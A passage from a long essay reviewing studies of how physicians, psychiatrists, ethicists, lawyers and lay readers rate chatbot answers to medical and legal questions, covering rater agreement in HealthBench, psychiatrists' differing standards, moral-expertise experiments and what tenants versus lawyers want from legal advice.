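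The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital, in 56.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for the people using them. The chatbot users did no better than the control group.

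Physicians who read the models' direct answers would have been right to approve nearly all the diagnoses. They could also have caught some of the bad advice about what to do, since the models got that wrong in more than 40% of cases even without a human user. But they would have learned little about how the participants would fare, because the success rate for naming the condition was at least 60 percentage points lower in conversations with users than in the direct test.

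Bean and colleagues trace the loss partly to what users told the chatbots. The replies changed dramatically with small details, such as whether a headache had developed "suddenly" or the patient had just been in Saudi Arabia. A reply that is reasonable for a headache described without further details can be disastrous for someone who forgot to mention that it came on in seconds. Nobody can tell from the text what the patient left out, though a physician might suspect that something is missing, and a good one would mark the chatbot down for not asking.

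The chatbots also often mixed good and poor recommendations, and users struggled to tell them apart. A physician might give such an answer partial credit for including the correct diagnosis, even though that doesn't help a patient who picks a wrong one from the list.

Bean and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that people are better off without chatbots, since chatbot users did about as well as the control group. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone with a real headache would know more about it and might try harder. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may ask better questions. But the exact numbers don't affect the trial's finding about testing, which is that neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted where the conversations with real people would fail.

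A clinician who tests a chatbot may also see different advice than patients get. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on 19 mental health cases, each written in three versions: a clinician's notes on a patient, a caregiver's description of a relative, and a patient's own quickly typed message with misspellings. Each model answered five questions about each version three times, for a total of 35,055 answers.

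The models recommended consulting a professional in 66% of their answers to clinicians and 95% of their answers to caregivers and patients. These percentages are rough because the human coders who checked this measure often disagreed about what counted as a recommendation, but all 41 models made the recommendation more often to caregivers and patients than to clinicians.

The advice on treatment differed even more. Lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant, is the only drug that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When the researchers asked what the models would recommend, the models mentioned the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to caregivers and 18% of answers to patients. When the researchers asked specifically about medication, the figures were 91%, 83% and 79%. The models could evidently connect the drug with the patient's description but usually didn't mention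 it unless the patient asked about medication.

It isn't clear whether this is a fault. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that involved a disorder, while the patient's version did so in only seven. Caution is reasonable when a patient describes uncontrolled eating without a diagnosis, because the person may have bulimia, and the models rated the stimulant a bad choice for bulimia. Flathers and colleagues did not define correct answers, because experts often disagree about which treatments suit a given case. The team also tested the models without the extra instructions and safety filters of consumer chatbots, so the public may get different answers.

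Whatever the reason for the difference, it affects who can detect a bad omission. A patient who has never heard of lisdexamfetamine won't notice that it's missing, and may give a kind answer about therapy the highest rating. A psychiatrist would notice at once, but if she tests the chatbot by typing in her own clinical notes, the drug will probably be there. She has to read what the chatbot tells someone who writes like a patient. The psychiatrist judging the antidepressant reply would have the same problem if he retried the question in his own words and included the diagnosis and the number of past episodes, which weren't in the woman's message.

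### Facts, aims and manner in medical answers

Clinicians are better than lay readers at judging medical facts, probably most of all when an answer leaves out something important. But one clinician is not enough, because two of them disagree in about 30% of comparisons. They should also mark answers without knowing the source, and the questions should come from patients. Lay readers add little to fact-checking, but they can report what they understood and what they would do next. The trial by Bean and colleagues suggests that a correct answer can fail when readers have to understand it and decide what to do.

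There is less evidence about the aims of advice, and the most relevant comes from the third scenario in the experiment by Landrum and colleagues. A woman asked whether to freeze her eggs to have children later, and participants read one of three replies: a neutral one, one that emphasised her autonomy, or one that gave priority to starting a family and conceiving naturally. Participants rated the third reply less credible (3.06) than the neutral one (3.42) or the one about autonomy (3.34). Yet the typical participant in each group said the reply was not politically biased. People seem to have reacted to the goal behind the third reply without describing it as bias.

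So lay readers can respond to the aims of medical advice, but a single credibility rating doesn't record what they objected to. It would be better to ask them what the answer assumes the patient wants. None of these studies tested whether clinicians judge aims better. Clinicians' habit of stressing safety may itself reflect an aim, and the woman who has gained weight on her antidepressant may care less about safety than they do.

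Lay readers' judgments should count for more than clinicians' on how empathetic and clear an answer is. In the study by Wang and colleagues, two psychiatrists found many more answers empathetic than two volunteers did, and clinicians may misjudge clarity as well. Afolabi and colleagues found that the ChatGPT answers physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The physicians didn't rate ease of understanding, so a developer who trained a chatbot only on their ratings could make its answers more complete without finding out that patients no longer understood them.

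## How far experts agree with one another

Physicians often disagree, as their split verdicts in *ClinAlign* showed, which makes it harder to defer to them. How a developer should respond depends on the cause of the disagreement. One physician may be stricter than the other, they may picture different patients, or they may want different things from a chatbot.

### How physicians mark answers in HealthBench

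The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries and 26 specialties, according to *Medmarks* (2026), and a language model generated most of the conversations.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The marker adds up the points for every criterion the answer meets and divides by the total of the positive points on offer. A result below zero counts as zero. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through a message from a clinician whose haemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment, with falling blood pressure. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician at once to call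 for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for the exact dose of clotting factor. It takes away 10 if the answer never directs the clinician to emergency help. The chatbot mentioned the fluids but neither the dose nor the call for help, so its score was

(7 − 10) / (10 + 7 + 8) = −0.12, which becomes 0

If a second physician thought the chatbot was clear enough in telling the clinician to call for help, she would award the 10 points and cancel the penalty. This disagreement over one sentence would move the score from the bottom of the scale to 17 / 25, or 0.68.

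OpenAI also had physicians mark chatbot answers against 34 shared criteria, which several physicians had already validated. 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met" on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Most cases (94.1%) had verdicts from only two physicians each.

Borgohain and Mariathas, who reanalysed these verdicts, quote a range of 55 to 75% for agreement between physicians. They also report that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which would put agreement near 78%. The 55 to 75% range probably refers to macro-F1, a measure that gives agreement on "not met" as much weight as agreement on "met". Physicians' macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the dataset's themes.

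Much of the 78% agreement could arise by chance, because physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two physicians marking criteria as met at that rate at random would agree in 65% of cases, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.36. Out of every 100 cases, roughly 66 get two passes, 12 get two fails and 22 get one of each. When one physician fails an answer on a criterion, a second therefore agrees only about half the time.

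### Stricter doctors, more doctors or more context

Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the verdicts into three parts. Differences in how strict physicians were overall accounted for 2.4%, and differences in how hard the criteria were to meet accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was a residual that depended on the case.

The 2.4% means that a typical physician's pass rate is within about 7 percentage points of the average. Removing the harshest and most lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the verdicts of seven outliers, the share of disputed cases fell by 0.06 percentage points. Rewording the criteria also seems unlikely to help much, because the choice of criterion explained at most 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Physicians disagreed about as often within their own specialty as outside it, but this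 is a weak test because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician marked.

The 81.8% is easy to misread as the share of the variance that comes from disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas describe it as noise in the physicians' judgment, but their model has no separate term for the quality of the answer. If two physicians both pass one answer and both fail another on the same criterion, that difference goes into the residual as well. A rough calculation separates the two. With two yes-or-no verdicts per case, the variance within cases is half the rate of disputes:

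0.225 / 2 = 0.1125, or 62% of the total variance of 0.1807

Subtracting the 2.4% for strictness leaves about 60% of the total for disagreement over particular cases. About 22% reflects real differences between answers, on which the physicians agreed.

Hiring more doctors can mean two things. A longer list of doctors, with two still marking each answer, would leave the rate of disputes where it is. Having more doctors mark each answer would make the average more repeatable. If r is the reliability of one doctor's mark, the reliability of the average of k doctors is

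k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When the correlation between individual doctors' ratings is 0.36, the average of two doctors' ratings has a reliability of 0.53, and it takes six doctors to pass 0.75. A second panel of six would then usually produce a similar average. But the average would only show what most doctors think, not whether the minority had a valid point.

No HealthBench physician marked the same case twice, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement would disappear if the same doctors looked again. In a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who re-examined a borderline breast biopsy repeated their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians are similarly inconsistent, many of their disagreements are closer to lapses than to differences of opinion.

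Giving physicians more context looks like a better way to reduce disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. That is about twice the rate and 2.55 times the odds. Where the question was clear but the medicine was unsettled, they disagreed on 13.4%. Doctors can probably agree that a good answer should admit the evidence is unsettled, but they have more trouble agreeing on an answer when they have to guess the patient's age, history or medication.

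Borgohain and Mariathas give this little weight because missing information explained only 3.4% of the variance. For a developer, the number of disputes is a more useful guide. Physicians disputed 19.2% of the tagged cases. If better context lowered the dispute rate for unclear questions to that of the others, the overall rate would fall to about 13%, removing nearly a third of the disputes. This assumes that missing information caused those disputes, but unclear questions may also be harder in other ways. The tags also covered only 8,526 cases, which may all come from HealthBench's theme on handling uncertainty, since their overall dispute rate matches that theme's.

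### Concrete and open-ended criteria

Physicians agree far more often when the criterion describes something they can observe directly. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two clinicians read 95 simulated emergency consultations in which a patient pressed a chatbot for treatment, and judged whether the chatbot gave in. Their kappa was 0.936, so they disagreed about roughly three conversations. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared physicians' verdicts with their colleagues' and reported an average kappa of 0.81 overall, but between 0.48 and 0.69 on whether an answer had applied the evidence properly. Agreement also varies with the subject. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians' agreement was 88% on emergency cases and 77% on a set of teaching cases.

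Some answers also make it harder for experts to agree. Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians mark the same answers from 11 chatbots, with each group giving 82,500 verdicts. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro-F1, ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the chatbot. The low scores often came from plausible answers that left something implicit, such as the point at which a symptom becomes an emergency, because physicians disagreed about whether to give credit for what was implied but not stated.

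All these figures concern whether an answer meets a given criterion, and they don't show that physicians agree on which criteria belong on the list. When Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to write their own answers to 285 cases, other physicians found that those answers met only 34% of the criteria. On HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 tasks taken from clinicians' own chats, physicians' answers scored 0.437 out of 1, according to *MDIA* (2026). Some of the shortfall is because busy doctors leave out things they consider obvious. Even so, the physicians who write checklists seem to expect much more than their colleagues would put in a reply.

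### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues presented a much smaller study in 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, but they looked more closely at the people doing the marking. Four chatbots each answered 90 invented messages about mental health. Some messages were blunt and others barely hinted at the problem. In one of the vague ones, a user describes an increasingly elaborate after-work routine but never mentions alcohol.

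The three psychiatrists practised with the rubric together for 90 minutes, then marked all 360 answers on eight factors without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 for boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its limits, to 0.295 for active listening. All eight values are poor by the usual convention.

The psychiatrists differed more over dangerous messages than over mild ones. Jafari and colleagues measured how far the marks for each answer lay from their average, in points on the five-point scale. The distance was 0.602 for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. These differences are modest, but nine of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide, self-harm or psychosis.

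The experts' average marks show where they disagreed. On every factor, 5 is the best mark, so a 5 for harm means the answer is harmless.

| Factor | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
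| All factors | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it couldn't. B wanted answers that would lead a person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. C stressed cultural context, since advice that suits one community may be wrong for another, and expected chatbots to be open about what they couldn't know.

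Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagree on principle. In their view, averaging the marks produces a compromise view that no psychiatrist holds, and longer training would only push the psychiatrists towards conformity.

The marks show that the psychiatrists had different standards, because the differences are too consistent to be random error. C gave a 2 for boundaries to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. But a consistent difference isn't necessarily based on principle, and three people are too few to tell. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so its effect can't be separated from that person's marking habits. People can also usually come up with reasons for their marks when asked, and the researchers held the interviews after the marking, to look for explanations of patterns they had already found.

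Jafari and colleagues also seem to have misread some of their own evidence. They take C's high marks for harm to mean that C saw more danger in the answers, which would fit with C's low marks for empathy and boundaries. On the printed rubric, however, a high mark means less danger. Unless C used the scale backwards, C thought the answers were safer than the other two psychiatrists did, but also found them cold and poorly labelled. A psychiatrist could reasonably hold that view.

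The wording of the rubric may have caused much of the disagreement over boundaries. A 2 means that the chatbot gives no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 means that it states its role clearly and recommends professional care where needed. Many answers probably recommended a professional without mentioning that the adviser was an AI, and no mark on the scale fits those. C based the mark on the missing disclaimer, and A based it on the referral. Two separate criteria, "says that it is an AI" and "recommends professional help", would probably have brought their marks much closer together. They would still disagree about whether a chatbot ought to give the disclaimer, but a developer could then see that this was what they disagreed about.

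Jafari and colleagues' result proves, as they say, that such disagreement can occur, and they call for other panels to repeat the study. The result doesn't show how common these three outlooks are among psychiatrists, and it doesn't rule out that better criteria could reduce the conflict.

### Why only one study found stable leanings

HealthBench's physicians seem to have almost no personal leanings, while the three psychiatrists have strong ones. Much of this difference comes from what each analysis could detect. The 2.4% in HealthBench reflects only how strict each physician is overall, so a physician who is strict about disclaimers and lenient about everything else would look average.

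An analysis with one number per psychiatrist can hide large disagreements on particular factors. It would make B and C look nearly interchangeable, because they differ by only 0.12 points over all factors, yet they differ by 1.41 points on boundaries. Borgohain and Mariathas tried adding a term for physicians who treat particular criteria differently. The term accounted for about half of the 15.8% of variance that they had credited to the criteria, so these differences could account for around 8% of the variance, three times as much as general strictness.

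The tasks also differ. A yes-or-no verdict on a specific criterion leaves less room for a personal standard than a five-point mark for empathy. One unusual marker on a panel of three supplies a third of the marks, but seven outliers among 186 have little effect, so a psychiatrist like C could easily go unnoticed among HealthBench's physicians.

The two studies agree that context matters. Psychiatrist B said that marking an answer meant imagining the person who would receive it, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Jafari and colleagues count this as a limit that no rubric can remove. HealthBench suggests that developers could reduce the problem by telling the markers more about the patient.

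### Whether ethicists are experts

"There's no blood test for a good response," psychiatrist B said. Psychiatrists can at least learn later whether a patient recovered. Developers might consult ethicists about what advice should aim for, but ethicists have no comparable way to check their judgments, and philosophers have long disputed whether moral expertise exists.

Peter Singer defended the idea of moral expertise in a 1972 article, *Moral Experts*. He argued that working out what one ought to do takes information, clear concepts and valid arguments. Moral philosophers are trained to work with concepts and arguments, and they have more time than most people to gather information. Singer therefore expected them to reach sound moral conclusions more often than people without those advantages. He didn't claim that philosophers are better people or that others should obey them.

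Sarah McGrath, one of the best-known sceptics about moral expertise, asks how anyone could identify the experts. We trust a weather forecaster because we can compare her forecasts with the weather. To check an ethicist's record, we would already have to know the right answers to moral questions. If we judge by our own opinions, we will pick the ethicist who agrees with us. Other sceptics object to deferring to moral experts at all. Someone who believes that an act is wrong only because an expert said so seems not to understand why it is wrong. Such understanding matters less when a patient takes a doctor's word about a dose.

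Researchers can test one prediction of Singer's argument without knowing the right answers to moral questions. If training improves moral judgment, irrelevant details should sway philosophers less than other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* by giving moral dilemmas to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities, and varying which dilemma came first.

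One pair of dilemmas involves a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push someone into its path. Many people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing someone. Some philosophers defend this distinction with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a death as a side effect can be permissible where causing one as a means to the same end is not. Someone who has just condemned the push may be less willing to approve of diverting the trolley, even though the right answers can't depend on which version a person reads first.

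The order of the cases affected all three groups by similar amounts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the same with dilemmas about acting versus failing to act, and about moral luck, where two people behave equally badly but only one of them causes harm. The order also substantially affected whether the philosophers endorsed a general rule afterwards, so some of them may have been fitting the rule to the verdict they had just given.

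For their next study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited hundreds of academics with graduate degrees, in philosophy or in other fields, and also tested whether wording affected their answers. They used versions of a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the original, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When researchers instead say that 400 people will die under the first programme, people become much more willing to gamble, even though the outcomes are the same.

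*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* reports that philosophers were again as susceptible as other academics to the wording and order of the trolley cases. A forced pause to consider other ways of describing the case didn't help. The effects were no smaller among people who knew these puzzles, had already held a stable opinion on them, or claimed expertise on the issues involved.

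Other irrelevant influences persist after training. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) used a knowledge test to confirm that its participants were experts on free will. Their views still varied with how extraverted they were.

The usual reply is the expertise defence. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, it holds that most early experiments on moral intuitions tested laypeople, so they didn't show that trained philosophers shared laypeople's failings. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that the defence requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from ordinary people's and better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results are direct evidence against the second requirement, at least for these puzzles. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested ethicists and laypeople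 on five biases and found that ethicists were prone to some of them but had a slight advantage in some cases.

A better reply is that ethicists are useful for working through hard questions, not for giving quick verdicts on puzzles. Singer's case rested on argument and time. An ethicist at work can spend weeks on a question, read objections and change her mind after talking to colleagues, which is far more than a short pause during a questionnaire allows. The experiments neither refute nor support this reply. They do give a developer reason to distrust the usual rating task, in which raters quickly judge one answer after another.

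Ethicists may therefore be more useful for their reasons than their marks. In the antidepressant case, an ethicist could point out that the chatbot treated life without medication as the woman's goal, though she had never said it was. Anyone can check that against the text. If a developer wants marks from ethicists, it should at least shuffle the order of the answers for each of them, so that order doesn't bias all their marks in the same direction.

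### What to do with a split panel

A developer first has to find out why the panel split, which the marks alone don't show. Each expert can add a sentence explaining their verdict and mention any fact that would change it. Repeating some answers unannounced a few weeks later would show how often experts disagree with their own earlier verdicts. Neither HealthBench nor the psychiatrist study included such repeats, though they would take little extra work.

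If the experts name a missing fact, the case should go back for more context. Suppose one psychiatrist approves of the advice to taper off the antidepressant because he assumes this is the patient's first episode of depression, while another rejects it because she assumes it is the third. The developer can write a version of the case for each assumption, and the psychiatrists may well agree on both. But the chatbot didn't know the number of episodes either, so the original case tests whether it asks, and the panel can probably agree on that.

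Disputes about facts call for evidence rather than a vote, so even criteria that physicians have agreed on need checking. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI's neglect of treatment outcomes, used a language model to compare HealthBench Professional's criteria with clinical guidelines. Guidelines supported about 89% of the 985 clinical criteria and contradicted 28. Guidelines can be wrong too, but when one contradicts a criterion, someone should at least look at the studies behind the guideline.

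Averaging marks makes sense when they vary without a pattern and the aim is to compare systems over many answers. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six diabetes clinicians marked answers written by a chatbot and by one another. Three clinicians marked each answer without being told its source. Over 864 ratings, the chatbot averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians 3.58. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.69 to 0.87, so quirks in individual ratings can't explain the gap, although six other clinicians might have rated the answers differently.

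An average can also hide one expert's warning. Marks of 5, 5 and 1 have the same mean as marks of 4, 4 and 3, but in the first case one expert may have spotted a lethal dose that the others overlooked. Someone should take a minute to read that expert's reason before the answer counts as acceptable, even though the reason may be mistaken. In HealthBench, a second physician confirmed a failing verdict only about half the time.

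The developer should report the panel as split when the experts have the same facts, each stand by their own verdicts on a second look, and still want different things. Whether a chatbot must keep reminding people that it is an AI is probably a dispute of this kind, as are many disputes between religious scholars of different traditions. Adding experts won't settle such a dispute. At the reliability that Jafari and colleagues measured for boundaries, it would take 32 psychiatrists to raise the reliability of their average rating to 0.75, and that average would be a precise midpoint between those who require a disclaimer and those who don't. Since a chatbot either gives a disclaimer or doesn't, the developer has to choose one policy, and should publish the split along with it so that nobody mistakes the choice for the profession's verdict.

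## Legal advice: what clients prefer and what lawyers require

Lawyers who assess a chatbot's answers argue about whether it should have answered at all as well as how good the answers are, while doctors argue mostly about quality. US states generally let only licensed lawyers advise people on their individual legal problems, and lawyers have professional and financial reasons to defend that rule. But many people who ask a chatbot can't afford a lawyer, and they may want an answer that a lawyer would tell the chatbot to withhold.

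### Advice that people would act on

In *Objection Overruled!* (2025), Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues ran three experiments with 288 people in total. They wrote 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, modelled on posts from a legal forum on Reddit. ChatGPT-4o answered all of them, and three lawyers each answered the questions in their own field. Every participant read all 18 questions, half with ChatGPT's answer and half with a lawyer's.

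In the first two experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

| Experiment | Participants | Chatbot's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who didn't know the source preferred the chatbot's advice both times, though by no more than half a point. Among those who knew, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that these participants raised their ratings of the lawyers' advice because they felt they ought to trust a professional. The evidence for this is thin. They calculated that the results were only about 1.6 times as likely if showing the source changed the gap as if it didn't.

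In the third experiment, 110 new participants rated how likely each answer was to have come from a lawyer. They scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means a participant would give a randomly chosen lawyer's answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen AI answer about 59% of the time.

The researchers measured preference and left accuracy to later work, so these results don't show whether the advice was right. Some of the answers clearly conflict. One person was building a metal fence when the council refused planning permission and insisted on timber. ChatGPT advised complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material, unless the building is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, someone who trusted ChatGPT might take down a legal fence. In another case, the asker seems to have got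 the name of a traffic law wrong. ChatGPT repeated the name and described an offence to go with it, while the lawyer worked out which Act the ticket probably referred to.

It isn't clear why people liked the chatbot's answers more. They were shorter, averaging 124 words compared with 170, but harder to read by a standard measure. Schneiders and colleagues wonder whether people mistook complexity for quality. Another possibility is that the chatbot was better at saying what to do next. One tenant's landlord had promised that a dog was fine, then threatened eviction over it. The lawyer only discussed whether a conversation can change a lease. ChatGPT was vaguer about the law but referred the tenant to a housing charity.

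The preference for the model matches that of lay readers judging medical answers in the NEJM AI study, but three lawyers who don't normally write one-paragraph advice are a poor sample of the profession. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) has the same weakness, because it compared the models with only one human expert. Its raters put that expert's advice on a consumer complaint below every model's.

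Outside experiments, people do act on such advice. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied Reddit users who had taken legal problems to AI. A minority checked the advice by asking other models, and some posted it for other users to evaluate. Others acted on it because it sounded like a lawyer and reassured them. Developers sometimes also mistake credibility for accuracy when they test their products. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (2025) had 100 users rate four legal systems for accuracy, and the developers' own system came first. Unless those users knew the law, they were rating how accurate the answers seemed.

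### What lawyers wanted in 2023

For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (2024), Cheong, Xia and colleagues asked legal experts how a chatbot should handle legal questions. In August 2023 they held seven online workshops with 12 attorneys, four law faculty members, three law students and a legal researcher. Each expert picked a few cases from a list of 20, then chose one of seven kinds of response or wrote their own. The mildest was a content warning. Two were kinds of refusal, and the other four were to give legal information, help the person work through the question, discuss possible outcomes, or recommend an action.

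Nobody chose the content warning, and few chose to recommend an action. Most of the experts accepted answers that gave legal information without a legal opinion. They would let a chatbot say that drunk driving is illegal in Washington, but not whether someone broke that law by falling asleep at the wheel of a parked car.

The researchers sorted the experts' considerations into 25 factors in four groups. The first covers the user, including where they live, how much law they know, what help they can afford and whether their story is reliable. The second covers the question, such as missing facts, the area of law, and whether the user risks prison or deportation. The third covers the AI system's accuracy, grasp of context, bias, confidentiality and accountability. The fourth covers effects on the user and other people, such as the victim in a harassment case.

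Many experts liked the idea of a chatbot that asks follow-up questions until the person knows what the legal problem is, as a law firm does in a first call. They thought a direct answer was risky because people leave out facts that would change it, and if the answer was wrong, the user would have no professional to hold responsible. A chatbot that helps someone prepare for a lawyer avoids some of this risk, but one attorney thought that even narrowing down the facts would start to make it the user's lawyer. Cheong and colleagues report only limited agreement on what chatbots should do, and some experts opposed any use of them for legal questions.

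Some of the experts' reasons are more relevant today than others. They worried about the models of 2023, which invented court cases, and the researchers expected such technical limits to change. But a lawyer's duty of confidentiality doesn't cover what users tell even a better model. If someone admits to a crime in a chat, prosecutors may be able to use it as evidence, however good the legal advice was. Experts who used AI more were also more open to detailed, personal answers, so a panel today might vote differently.

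### What chatbots do now

Developers have since moved towards letting their chatbots give more advice. In 2023, Anthropic told its chatbot Claude to suggest consulting a lawyer and to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice. In its 2026 guidelines, Anthropic compares Claude to a friend with the knowledge of a doctor, lawyer and financial adviser.

Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, took 65 court cases about people who had given legal help without a licence and turned each into a conversation in which a user asks for the same help. They gave these conversations to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. A language model then compared the 26,910 replies with rubrics based on the judges' reasoning, and classed 58.4% as legal advice that only a lawyer may give. Newer models gave such advice more often. The rate for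 Claude Fable 5, released after Anthropic changed its guidelines, was 35.6 percentage points higher than for the older Claude Haiku 4.5, though the two models also differ in other ways.

Escher and colleagues also say that newer models refer people to lawyers less often, but the evidence is weaker, because chance alone would produce a trend that strong about 8% of the time. Overall, 81% of replies suggested a lawyer or another source of expert help. These suggestions became less common as a conversation went on, falling by a median of 12.6 points between the first reply and the second.

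The 58.4% includes correct advice as well as wrong advice, so it is not an error rate. To judge quality, four attorneys each read ten of the conversations. Much like the experts of 2023, they complained that the chatbots didn't ask for the facts they needed. They also thought the chatbots accepted the user's view of the problem too readily. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several models suggested ways to do it, such as filing for bankruptcy. The foreclosure attorney would first have asked about the owner's finances, because some people do better by using the delay to sell the house themselves.

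The immigration attorney had the opposite worry about a chatbot that asked about visa overstays and arrests, because nothing protected the answers. Both complaints are reasonable, so it is hard to write one rule for chatbots. A chatbot could avoid the problem by saying which facts matter and why, without asking for them. For example, it could tell every user that anyone who has overstayed a visa should see an immigration lawyer before sending in a form.

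The review can't show whether people would be better off without the advice, because the attorneys compared it with good legal practice, which many of these users could never afford. The attorneys also read the court case and the researchers' labels alongside each conversation. No lawyers' answers were mixed in, so the attorneys knew they were judging a machine.

### Criteria from the public and from lawyers

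Lawyers who judge an answer have to guess what clients need. Margaret Hagan, who directs the Legal Design Lab at Stanford, also asked the clients. In *Towards Human-Centred Standards for Legal Help AI* (2024), she interviewed community members about problems such as an eviction notice, to balance what legal experts say the public wants. She then combined the two views in *Measuring What Matters*, in which 46 community members tried out AI legal tools and commented on them, 21 legal professionals ranked the criteria for a good answer, and legal experts rated real AI answers.

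Both groups gave low priority to citations to statutes and cases, although lawyers often assume citations make advice credible. Users mainly wanted to know what to do next and where to find help.

Clients and lawyers disagreed about warnings. Lawyers and regulators routinely call disclaimers essential, according to Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks*. Hagan found that too many warnings can stop people from doing anything, and that "consult a lawyer" is little use to someone who can't. She does want warnings about specific dangers. For instance, many states let tenants withhold rent when a landlord won't make repairs, but a tenant who gets the procedure wrong can be evicted. A lay reader would probably welcome an answer that mentioned only the right to withhold rent.

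Hagan's summary doesn't give the rankings, and the two groups did different tasks, so we can't tell how much they disagreed. She argues that a slightly less precise answer with clear steps can be worth more than an accurate one without them, and gives the example of telling a tenant to respond to an eviction case within a short time, "often 7 days". This is in tension with her report that the most harmful errors concern procedure, including deadlines. If the tenant has only five days, her example contains such an error. It would be safer to fail any answer with a wrong deadline and compare the rest on how clearly they explain what to do.

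Lawyers have since written much longer lists of criteria. *LexRubric* (2026) has 12,337 criteria for 649 Chinese legal tasks, or about 19 per task. Fewer than a third concern legal accuracy. Before writing them, the lawyers agreed on standards for common situations, including urgent deadlines, missing facts and readers with different needs. So lawyers do judge an answer on more than legal accuracy, though these criteria reflect a lawyer's idea of what a client can follow.

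Even a rubric written by lawyers can miss what they value. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used prompts to produce work at three intended quality levels for each of 30 commercial legal tasks. Practising attorneys matched the intended order 67% of the time when they chose the better of two documents, but only 54% of the time when they scored documents against a rubric, which also took them more than twice as long. LegalBench2 (Guha, 2026), a set of tests that includes civil legal aid, also relies on lawyers' choices between answers, because experts can reasonably disagree about which answer is better.

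These results are less useful for judging advice to a tenant. Yang and colleagues created the quality levels themselves, so some of the differences between them might not belong in a rubric about substance. An attorney's preference for one of two answers also doesn't show whether both have the deadline wrong.

### A tenant with an eviction notice

Suppose a tenant receives an eviction notice with court papers. She is two months behind on rent, her heating has been broken since January, and she can't afford a lawyer. She asks two chatbots what to do.

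One answer tells a tenant facing eviction that the law varies from place to place, and urges her to contact a lawyer or a legal aid office. The other names the form for a written response, explains that the broken heating may be a defence, and says she probably has seven days to file, though that deadline might be wrong.

A lawyer may well prefer the first answer, because it contains no errors and a client who followed it would get proper advice. The tenant would probably prefer the second. Which is better depends on whether she can get a lawyer. Glover (2025), in *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools*, writes that legal aid organisations funded by the Legal Services Corporation turn away at least half of the requests they receive, and over 60% in Boston.

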